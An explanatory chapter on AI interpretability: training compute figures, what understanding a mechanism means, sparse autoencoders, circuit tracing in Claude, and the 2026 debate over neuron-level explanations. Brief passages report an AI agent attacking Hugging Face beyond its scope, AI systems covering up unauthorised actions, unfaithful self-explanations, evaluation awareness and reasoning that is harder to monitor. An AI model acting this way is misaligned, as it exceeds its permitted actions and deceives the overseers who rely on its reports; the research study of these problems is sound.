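Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable models at the time. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points out that this count includes the training that follows next-word prediction. A commenter there adds that the largest Claude models may still have taken more than 10²⁶ operations.

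Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Chinchilla needed about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, and 10²⁶ is 170 times as much. Training compute grew a lot between 2022 and 2026, but Kaplan's figures mean that outsiders had overestimated how much the newest models needed.

The loss doesn't reflect the training that follows next-word prediction, and Kaplan's other evidence concerns that later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3, which had more training in reasoning, scored 149. The tests used somewhat different settings, so small differences in score may not mean much.

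The finding that models with equal losses have equal abilities applies to models trained only to predict the next word. Further training can make such models very different, so these cases are consistent with the finding.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives more weight to prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that most other methods harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of text. He could accept all of Kaplan's figures and reply that the later training only brings out what the model had already learned. The scores alone can't settle this, because they measure what a model can do after all its training and don't separate what each stage contributed.

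OpenAI's data suggest that the answer has varied over time. Mowshowitz points out that its models' loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of OpenAI's progress must have come from later training and from models that reason before answering. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of its own code, and its method could account for some of the apparent change. Even if the whole change is real, it doesn't show whether OpenAI used more computation or used it better.

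Researchers can try to separate the gains from more computation from the gains from better methods by asking how much computation last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a company trains a new model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to do as well. The new methods are therefore about three times as efficient.

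But some methods help much more at large scale. One is the design of the Mistral model described earlier, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. In another of Davidson's invented examples, such a design saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If a company adopts the design and also scales up, no single percentage of the gain can be credited to the design, because the design and the added scale each made the other more valuable.

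Scale also helps people find better algorithms. Lourie, Cho and colleagues note that experiments now cost developers more than the final training run. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that pays for serving customers, but some pays for the many small training runs researchers use to test which ideas are worth using in a large one.

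This makes the size of a training run a poor measure of what the resulting model can do. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish, now at Anthropic, said that a rule covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have missed the July attack on Hugging Face. He wants to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ and have regulators look at what models can do.

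## What it means to understand a mechanism

Neither a test score nor a scaling law shows how a network gets its answers. Researchers do know this for the small network that does clock arithmetic, and they know a good deal about induction heads. But people use the word "understand" loosely. An engineer who can list every part of a system and a customer who has heard a convincing explanation may both mistakenly say they understand it.

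### Entities, activities and missing arrows

In much of biology, explaining something means describing its mechanism. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are things, and activities are what they do. For instance, when one neuron signals to another, it releases molecules that drift across a gap and bind to receptors on the second neuron, which changes that neuron's voltage. Organisation matters too, because the neurons must be close together and the steps must happen in order.

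If we draw a mechanism as A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities. When nobody can say which activity an arrow stands for, the explanation has a gap, even if we know everything about A, B and C.

Induction heads fit the definition well. The entities are two attention heads, and their activities are copying and matching. The process starts when "Ms" appears again and finishes with a higher probability for "Okafor". By contrast, "the model has learned to continue patterns" describes a start and a finish but not the entities or activities that connect them.

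Machamer and colleagues were writing about neurobiology and molecular biology, and they left open how far the definition extends. Large networks create an odd problem for it because we know every step from input to output, even in a network with a trillion parameters. Each step is a multiplication, an addition or a fixed function that anyone can look up. The complete list of steps is an explanation of a sort, but no person could follow it, so we need to say what kind of description we want.

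### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can describe a system that processes information. *Blueprints of the Mind* gives the questions to ask at each level.

1. The computational level: what problem does the system solve, and why that one?
2. The algorithmic level: how does it represent the input and output, and what procedure gets from one to the other?
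3. The implementation level: what physically carries out the procedure?

The adder built from NAND gates adds two numbers by writing them in binary and carrying from column to column, and transistors perform these steps. A child with a pencil solves the same problem by nearly the same procedure, with very different materials. The clock network solves a similar problem, addition that wraps around at 113, but its procedure uses rotations. The network could run on the same chip as the adder, so someone who studied only the chip's transistors would have trouble discovering which procedure it was using.

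The number of levels is partly a matter of convention. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, listed four and called them "nearly independent". More importantly, understanding a system at one level doesn't automatically mean understanding it at the others.

For a language model, we know the implementation level completely. We know part of the computational level, because developers first train the model to predict the next token, but that doesn't tell us which problem the network is solving when it translates a sentence or finds a bug. We know least about the level between these two, which describes the procedure the network follows.

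### Opacity with nothing hidden

Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know everything about it that is relevant to knowledge, such as the steps that justify its result. A process can therefore be opaque to a doctor but not to an engineer, and it can stop being opaque to someone as they learn more. It is essentially opaque to a person if they could never know everything relevant, given the kind of creature they are.

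Whether a large network is essentially opaque depends on what we count as relevant. The Mistral model described earlier uses 49 billion parameters for each token, with roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Someone who checked one operation a second would need about 3,100 years to check a single token. The model will always be opaque to us if every operation is relevant, but it may only be opaque for now if a short description of the procedure is enough. The philosopher Claus Beisbart treats opacity as a matter of degree, based on how difficult it is for people to know and understand why the outcomes arise. That seems more useful for comparing networks, because nearly all of them are opaque by Humphreys's definition.

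In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency and shows that we can have one without the others.

Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a system carries out. People can lack it even for programs they wrote themselves. Climate modellers, for example, add patches that make a model work but have no basis in theory, until nobody can say clearly what the whole program does.

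Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists ran the same model in two standard software packages, got different results, and so discovered coding errors that nobody in their field had noticed.

Run transparency is knowing what happened during one run of a program, including the hardware and the data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and reading the code would not reveal this.

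Mistral has published its model's parameters, so people who run a copy on their own machines can record every number it produces. This gives them nearly complete run transparency, much more than a customer who only receives answers over the internet has. People running a copy can also trace how the code and parameters turn any input into an output, so they have structural transparency in a limited sense. Creel points out that with so many tiny parts, such a trace doesn't show how much each part contributed or why the network succeeded. They lack functional transparency because they don't know what algorithm the network learned, even if they know the algorithm used to train it.

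Philosophers disagree about how much understanding a mechanism matters for trust. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, would instead justify belief in a system's output by the system's reliability. But first we need a way to tell whether anyone understands the mechanism.

### Naming the parts

We can test someone's claim to understand a system in at least four ways, roughly in order of difficulty. We can ask them to name its parts and say what they do, to predict its behaviour in new conditions, to predict what happens if we change a part, or to build something that does the same thing. A person can pass any of these tests without understanding the system, though the later ones are harder to pass by luck.

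The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long, and its usual form has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of the connections between these neurons, which they had traced from electron microscope images. The map includes about 5,000 chemical synapses. Researchers used it, along with a laser to kill particular neurons, to work out the circuit by which a worm backs away from a touch.

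But the map alone doesn't explain the worm's behaviour. It shows where neurons connect, but not how strongly, and often not whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. Neurons also affect each other through molecules that drift well beyond the synapse. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses differed from what models based on the wiring had predicted. Thompson's evolved circuit also behaved in ways its wiring diagram didn't predict.

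Researchers have had to fill these gaps when building simulations. BAAIWorm, which a Beijing team published in December 2024, connects 136 simulated neurons to a simulated body and environment, and the simulated worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. The team found the connection strengths by fitting the model to recordings of neural activity, so the model's success shows that some set of strengths can produce the movement, but not that living worms use the same ones.

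In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used standard methods from neuroscience to analyse a processor as if it were a brain. The processor, the MOS 6502, was used in early home computers and has 3,510 transistors, and how it works was already known. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed every connection accurately enough for a simulation of it to start up games such as *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*.

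The methods produced many labels. A program that sorted transistors by their connections found several "types", although the chip physically has only one. Some of these types matched jobs such as storing a value. Some transistors switched on most often when the latest dot on the screen had a certain brightness. A neuroscientist might call such a neuron a brightness detector, but the transistors that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting brightness. Another analysis correctly identified the chip's clock signal. These results fell far short of what an engineering student learns about the chip, which is that it fetches an instruction, decodes it, does the arithmetic and stores the result.

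### Predicting what the system will do

The simulated chip predicts the real chip's behaviour perfectly, and a copy of a language model predicts the original's output perfectly if both get the same input and the same random draws. Neither running a copy nor predicting from a long record requires understanding the system. Babylonian astronomers forecast eclipses from repeating cycles without knowing what the moon was or why it moved as it did.

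A fair test would therefore require the proposed explanation to predict what happens in conditions that weren't used to form it. It is even more impressive if the explanation predicts a mistake, as the account of induction heads does when the second "Ms" refers to someone new.

Failing to predict what a system will do is weaker evidence of poor understanding than it seems, since even someone who knows every rule of the Game of Life can't foresee what the R-pentomino will do without running it.

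### Changing a part

If we understand what a part does, we should be able to predict what will happen when we remove or alter it. Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. For 1,565 of the transistors, removal made no difference, and for 1,560, no game would start. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games from starting but not others.

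The chip's transistors do simple jobs, such as one step of an addition, so it would be misleading to call one a "*Donkey Kong* transistor" because only that game needs it. Knowing which games need a particular step tells us little about the step itself. Somebody with the full table of results could predict how removing any transistor would affect any of the three games, but would still know almost nothing about how the chip works or which transistors a fourth game would need.

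Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, had made fun of the same habit in his own field. His imaginary biologists know only that a radio is a box that plays music. They remove its parts one at a time and find that the music stops without a long metal object, which they name the Most Important Component. A student then finds radios that play without it but need a graphite object instead. Two camps argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which object the radio needs. The objects are presumably aerials for different wavebands. The biologists' observations are all correct, but they still can't explain how a radio turns waves into sound.

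Knowing what a system's parts look like and how they connect can be useful. If one component of a broken radio is black and smells burnt, replacing it will probably fix the radio. This knowledge won't help if the fault is in the components that someone has to tune, because their settings don't show in their appearance or connections. A trained neural network consists almost entirely of tuned components, though we can read their settings exactly.

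Lazebnik blames the lack of a formal language. An engineer's circuit diagram gives the value of each component in standard symbols, and lets another engineer recognize familiar modules, such as an amplifier, in a device they have never seen. Neural networks already have a formal, quantitative description in their code and parameters. But people can't recognize modules by looking at it, and this part of Lazebnik's remedy is harder to achieve.

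Researchers have some reason to expect better results with networks than with brains, because they can give a network any input, change any number inside it, and repeat the experiment exactly. Jonas and Kording note that they would have learned more from removing transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, which is very hard to arrange in an animal.

### Rebuilding the function

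The most demanding test is to describe a part so accurately that someone could build a substitute and put it in the original's place. The builder should have to work from the description alone, because it is possible to copy a part without understanding it. The artificial networks that imitated a rat's neuron did so very accurately, but training had found their parameters, so researchers then had to explain the networks too.

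The account of the clock network passes this test, since a programmer could turn its four steps into a working program in an afternoon. But a program that used the ordinary method, adding the two numbers and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, would give the same answers. A successful rebuild therefore shows that a procedure works, but not that the original network uses it. To show that, the rebuilt program should also make the same errors as the network and respond in the same way when we interfere with its intermediate steps. Nanda and colleagues got evidence from this kind of interference when they removed parts of the network's calculation.

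### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to match the emotions in the photographs. A scan covers thousands of points. If researchers test 10,000 of them and accept any result that chance would produce one time in 1,000, they should expect about ten false alarms. Statistical corrections for this existed, but researchers often didn't use them.

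*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures from research on neural networks. Here the equivalent of the dead fish is a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing. Several popular methods still produce explanations of such a network. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some of the heat maps that highlight the "important" parts of an image still look plausible after someone randomises the network's parameters. Another method, the sparse autoencoder, uses a second network to express the numbers in a layer as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. People or programs then try to label these features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that in many settings the features from random language models scored about as well as those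 from trained ones, including on how well a program could describe them.

The proposed remedy is to use random networks as a control group. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, and count how many copies score at least as well as the trained one. With k such copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If 3 copies out of 100 match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test need not take much compute.

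*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this to probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to read information from a network's internal numbers. Probes on BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance at every layer. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. This is probably because even a random network gives "awful" its own consistent pattern of numbers, and a probe can learn that this pattern goes with bad reviews. The probes on BERT were picking up the words in the reviews, and perhaps nothing that BERT had learned.

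Some findings hold up under this comparison. Other probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's internal numbers. The model's first representation of the names already accounted for about 45% of the variation, and passing it through randomised layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end the difference was clearly more than chance. So the model had learned something about geography in those layers, though much less than a comparison with pure guessing would suggest.

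Beating a random network is a weak test, as the paper accepts. It shows that training made a difference, but a wrong explanation can also pass. A more serious problem is that several explanations may fit equally well. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Switching off either unit alone changes nothing, because the other still carries the input. One researcher may report that the network works through A, and another that it works through B. Both explanations predict every normal output and are equally simple, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

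We can tell the explanations apart by setting A to 1 while the input is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead refutes the explanation that mentions only A, which leaves the one that includes both units. This was easy because we knew which units to set. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards guarantee a unique explanation, and they found many incompatible ones in very small networks. In a large network with backup routes that operate only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which experiments would tell such explanations apart.

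The broader recommendation is therefore to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions it is meant to answer, how uncertain it is, and which other explanations the evidence has not ruled out. This would make many published claims more modest. It would not prevent anyone from finding a network's real mechanism, since someone who believes there is one still needs evidence that rules out the alternatives.

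### Satisfying explanations and self-explanations

Most people who ask for an explanation of an AI system's decision want the reasons for it, not the mechanism that produced it. A doctor, for example, wants to know why a program diagnosed flu. LIME, a common tool, runs the program on slightly different versions of the patient's record, measures how the diagnosis changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. It may show that sneezing and a headache counted towards flu and that the absence of fatigue counted against it.

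*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) would class this explanation as functional, because it relates inputs to outputs without following the operations between them, and local, because it concerns a single case. It can be accurate and useful within those limits, but two networks with different mechanisms could receive the same explanation for this patient and give different outputs for the next one.

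Whether an explanation satisfies us is a poor guide to its accuracy. Creel notes that doctors often refuse to use diagnostic programs that give no reasons, even ones that reduce errors. A plausible reason would presumably persuade some of them without making the diagnoses any better. The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* warns that researchers who look only at a finished network, and not at how it developed during training, will struggle to tell a pleasing story from a useful analysis.

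When a user asks a language model for its reasons, the reply is more text from the same network, and it may not describe the calculation behind the original answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models worked multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, and their step-by-step justifications didn't mention the pattern. People do this too. In a study from the 1970s, shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings favoured the pair on the far right, then said they had chosen it for its quality.

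When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, it reads its own words back as it continues, so the reasoning can be part of the mechanism. The reasoning can also be revealing, as when one of OpenAI's agents wrote that its attack on Hugging Face was out of scope. Researchers can test whether a particular answer depended on the written reasoning by changing part of that reasoning. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The answers changed often on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

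## How much of a trained network is understood

Editing a model's written reasoning tests only the work the model writes down. The rest happens inside its layers, and to explain it, researchers must first decide what to treat as the parts. The obvious candidate is the single unit, usually called a neuron. A large model can have more than a million units, in layers that alternate with attention layers.

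If every unit responded to one recognisable thing, researchers could at least draw up a parts list. For years that looked hopeless.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

The best-known example of a hard-to-interpret unit comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which one unit responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Language models seemed even harder to interpret. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls two discouraging results from 2023. Anthropic researchers rated how well they could explain the units of a small language model, and the median unit scored 0 out of 14. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of units interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

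The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units by storing each concept as a pattern across several units. Each unit would then take part in many patterns.

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes how two units could represent five concepts. The two units' outputs are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a graph, and the concepts are the corners of a regular pentagon, each at distance 1 from the origin. "Dog" could be (1, 0), "apple" (0.31, 0.95) and "heart" (−0.81, 0.59), with the other two concepts below the horizontal axis. The horizontal unit is then positive for three of the five concepts, so anyone who studied it alone would see it respond to unrelated things.

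A later layer can still tell the concepts apart. It scores each concept by multiplying each of the two outputs by the concept's matching coordinate and adding the products. When only "dog" is present, "dog" scores 1, "apple" 0.31 and "heart" −0.81, so the correct concept has the highest score. But if "dog" and "heart" are present together, the outputs add up to (0.19, 0.59). "Apple" then scores 0.62, while "dog" and "heart" score only 0.19 each, so the later layer wrongly detects "apple".

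Superposition works only when few concepts are present at once, which is often true of text. Adding units makes room for many more concepts. Anthropic trained a toy network that had to handle 400 features with 30 units. Thirty units form 435 pairs, so even a crude scheme could have given each feature its own pair.

### Sparse autoencoders

If networks do store concepts this way, researchers have to recover the patterns before they can read anything. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this by turning the outputs x of one layer into a much longer list of feature values f, and then rebuilding x from the list:

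f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, b, V and c to make the following quantity small:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term measures the difference between the rebuilt outputs x̂ and the originals. The second term grows with the sum of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each feature adds its own pattern to x̂. Researchers fix the length of these patterns because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the second term by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the patterns to compensate. People or programs label a feature by reading the texts on which it is active.

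For the pentagon, a good autoencoder would have five features and would describe (1, 0) as "dog" alone. But it would describe (0.19, 0.59) as "apple" at 0.62, even when the outputs came from "dog" and "heart" at 1 each. Both descriptions rebuild the outputs perfectly, and the second term favours the one with the smaller total. An autoencoder can only separate concepts that the network itself mostly keeps apart.

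Early results were encouraging. *The Story So Far* describes a feature for God in a simple model with 512 units, and Anthropic later extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that artificially activating a feature predictably changes the model's behaviour. It also describes the number of features as a knob, since using more features gives a finer view of the network. Being able to adjust the number is convenient for researchers, but it makes it harder to claim that the features are the network's real parts.

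### Tracing Claude 3.5 Haiku

A list of features leaves out how the features affect one another, so it still doesn't describe a mechanism. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tried to trace those connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

Lindsey and colleagues trained a set of 30 million features as a substitute for the model's units. For a single prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the answer, discarded the weak influences, and drew the rest as a graph. The features don't reproduce the model perfectly, so the graph also contains "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. Because the graph describes the substitute, they tested it by changing features in the original model.

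In one example, researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which operated alongside the two-step route.

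The model also used parallel routes to add 36 and 59.

1. One path is approximate. It combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and finds that the sum is near 92.
2. The other path is exact but covers only the last digit. It combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and finds that the sum ends in 5.

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the right answer. Neither path carries a 1, which the adder made of NAND gates would have to do.

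Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is a correct way to add, but their graph for the same conversation again showed the two paths. They suggest that the model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text but learns to add from the corrections made in training, so its explanation need not match its method.

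The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active even in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one case, the model had to predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995. When the researchers swapped this feature for the one that adds 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The model had learned something about addition that it could reuse, not just a list of sums in the form "36 + 59 =".

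They also found signs of shared meaning across languages. When they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features they had labelled as multilingual were active in all three cases. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with the features for "synonym" from an English prompt. The model gave a suitable synonym in each language, although the substitute features had to be about six times as strong as normal. Shared features like these are roughly the kind of internal variable that would make translation emergent in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, but the experiment covers only single words.

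These examples are successes, but Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also doesn't explain why attention heads draw on some earlier words and not others. In the French example, the features for "opposite" work partly by changing which words the heads draw on, and the graph can't show how.

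### The 2026 dispute over units

An explanation of a substitute may be wrong about the original network, so it would be better to study the original's units directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that this was more feasible than most people had assumed. They found that explanations using units needed no more parts than explanations using autoencoder features, and that about 100 units were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task.

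Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in October. In current models, a unit's output can be positive or negative, and he treats each sign, or "pole", separately. In Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model with published parameters, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand about 2 to 4% of poles.

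One researcher thinks that he and others misread the early evidence. The last layer of InceptionV1 looked incoherent. But when he trained networks of the same size on the same data, using later design improvements, 99 to 100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. Superposition predicts that a network with too few units will mix unrelated concepts. In his experiments, smaller networks instead had units for broader concepts, such as one unit for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds.

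Cammarata also argues that many odd mixtures make sense once we know how they developed. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explanation is plausible, but it shows how much freedom raters have. Someone willing to connect "iy" with "do it yourself" could probably connect many other pairs, so it would help to know how often raters find "one job" in texts drawn from different units. Cammarata calls the percentages preliminary and says they depend on where he sets the thresholds.

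Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made firmer measurements in a companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which divides many of its units into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token. When they kept the most strongly active units in the chosen experts, about 8% of the total, and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

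They call the effect modest, and it is much smaller than most people would expect from switching off more than nine-tenths of those units. But it may not be trivial. Gopher's predicted loss is only 1.3% higher than Chinchilla's, yet Gopher did clearly worse on MMLU. The models and texts are different, so the comparison is rough.

Each layer of a language model reads from a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its results to that list. A unit always adds the same pattern, multiplied by its output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore studied what each unit adds rather than what activates it.

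One unit in Llama-3.1-8B is active both in a text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a text about the Gospel of John. In both texts it makes the word "John" more likely, so its effect is consistent even though the texts that activate it seem unrelated. In the sampled cases, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

They read these contributions with the Jacobian lens, a tool for identifying which concepts the numbers in the middle of a network represent. A month earlier, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had reported in *Circuits Updates* that noisy data corrupts the averages behind this lens, and that an improved version more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. A better lens could therefore raise or lower the 1% figure.

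#### Replies to the new findings

Tigges and colleagues measured only one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group that posts online as inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many units each of 23 models needed to stay within that limit. In all four families of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their units. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of units grew much faster than the share fell.

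| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Units needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The 8% figure also leaves out an expert that Goodfire's model uses for every token and that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. According to inneratom-ai, the model kept about 18% when that expert's units are counted.

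Units inside experts may look more selective than they are. A part of the network called the router decides which experts receive each token, and an expert that receives mostly numbers will contain units that respond only to numbers. In two other models with experts, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering program instead of the router, and the units looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model or tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

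testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different objection, about the choice of texts. People wanted to look inside networks largely to foresee what they would do in unfamiliar situations, but descriptions that work on ordinary documents may fail on gibberish, on patterns the model has never met, or on prompts written to get round its safeguards. This is distribution shift again, applied to the explanation instead of the model. testingthewaters calls for experiments but doesn't report any, so the descriptions may still hold up well.

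Both sides could be partly right about superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need to compress information is greatest, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference, as when "dog" and "heart" together produced "apple". If so, researchers can read what each neuron adds to the stream but will still have trouble reading the stream.

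### Readable parts and unexplained wholes

Even if every unit had a short, accurate description, reading the descriptions would be slow. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 units for each token, which is a word or part of a word. At five seconds per description, it would take about 400 hours, or 50 working days, to learn what was active while the model produced one token.

We still wouldn't know how the parts work together. Any two of those units could affect each other's contribution, and there are about 41 billion pairs. Most pairs presumably don't matter, but we would have to find the ones that do. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units. These units mostly represent related concepts, so each one makes sense, but no single unit contains the fact. Biologists with the complete wiring diagram of *C. elegans* were in a similar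 position.

A coarse-grained description would help, like the four-step account of the clock network. Lindsey and colleagues produced shorter descriptions of Claude by grouping related features by hand, but they warn that these simplifications are subjective and lose information. They say their most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind even simple responses. There may be no short, accurate description of most behaviour, or researchers may not have found the right concepts yet, as with superconductivity for many years. Nobody can tell from the failures so far which is true.

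### Two teams change their aims

Neel Nanda, who had worked out the clock network with his colleagues, was among the Google DeepMind researchers who gave up full reverse-engineering as their main goal. They announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025). They would now choose problems that matter for the safety of future AI and judge their methods by results on concrete tasks.

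Disappointment was one reason. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, largely trying to rebuild layers more accurately with fewer features, and came to think that this told them little about whether the features were useful. They learned more by trying autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from interpretable features would cope better with new kinds of data, but this mostly turned out to be false. Autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods usually did better once researchers knew what they wanted to find.

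Researchers have also listed obstacles that more effort might not remove. Autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which hides what the first part did. Models also increasingly work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so explaining a single token covers less and less of what they do.

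Partial understanding had proved useful; researchers at Anthropic, for example, used it to partly correct for evaluation awareness in tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The DeepMind team described ambitious work as one bet among several. Nanda said more bluntly, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

A critic replied in *the pragmatic interpretability trap* that judging research by its results on tasks gradually drives out research whose purpose is understanding. Methods that look inside a model take more resources than the simpler methods they compete with. The work that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. This risk seems real, though the DeepMind team does allow tasks that involve making a prediction from an explanation and checking it, which is a reasonable test of understanding.

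Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favoured work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and would also study how models think at other levels of detail.

Lindsey's first reason is that safety work now needs interpretability, whereas the DeepMind team had stressed disappointing progress. Reading what models write is becoming less dependable for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions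 they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know why a model acted as it did and can't wait for a complete theory of networks.

Some of this nearer-term work uses the units themselves. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, even though the models did badly on tests of it. The units helped to show how the knowledge was hidden.

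### What researchers can explain now

Researchers have made the most progress in naming parts. In several models with published parameters, they can say what many units respond to or contribute, at least for ordinary text. But naming parts is also the weakest test of understanding, as the microprocessor study showed.

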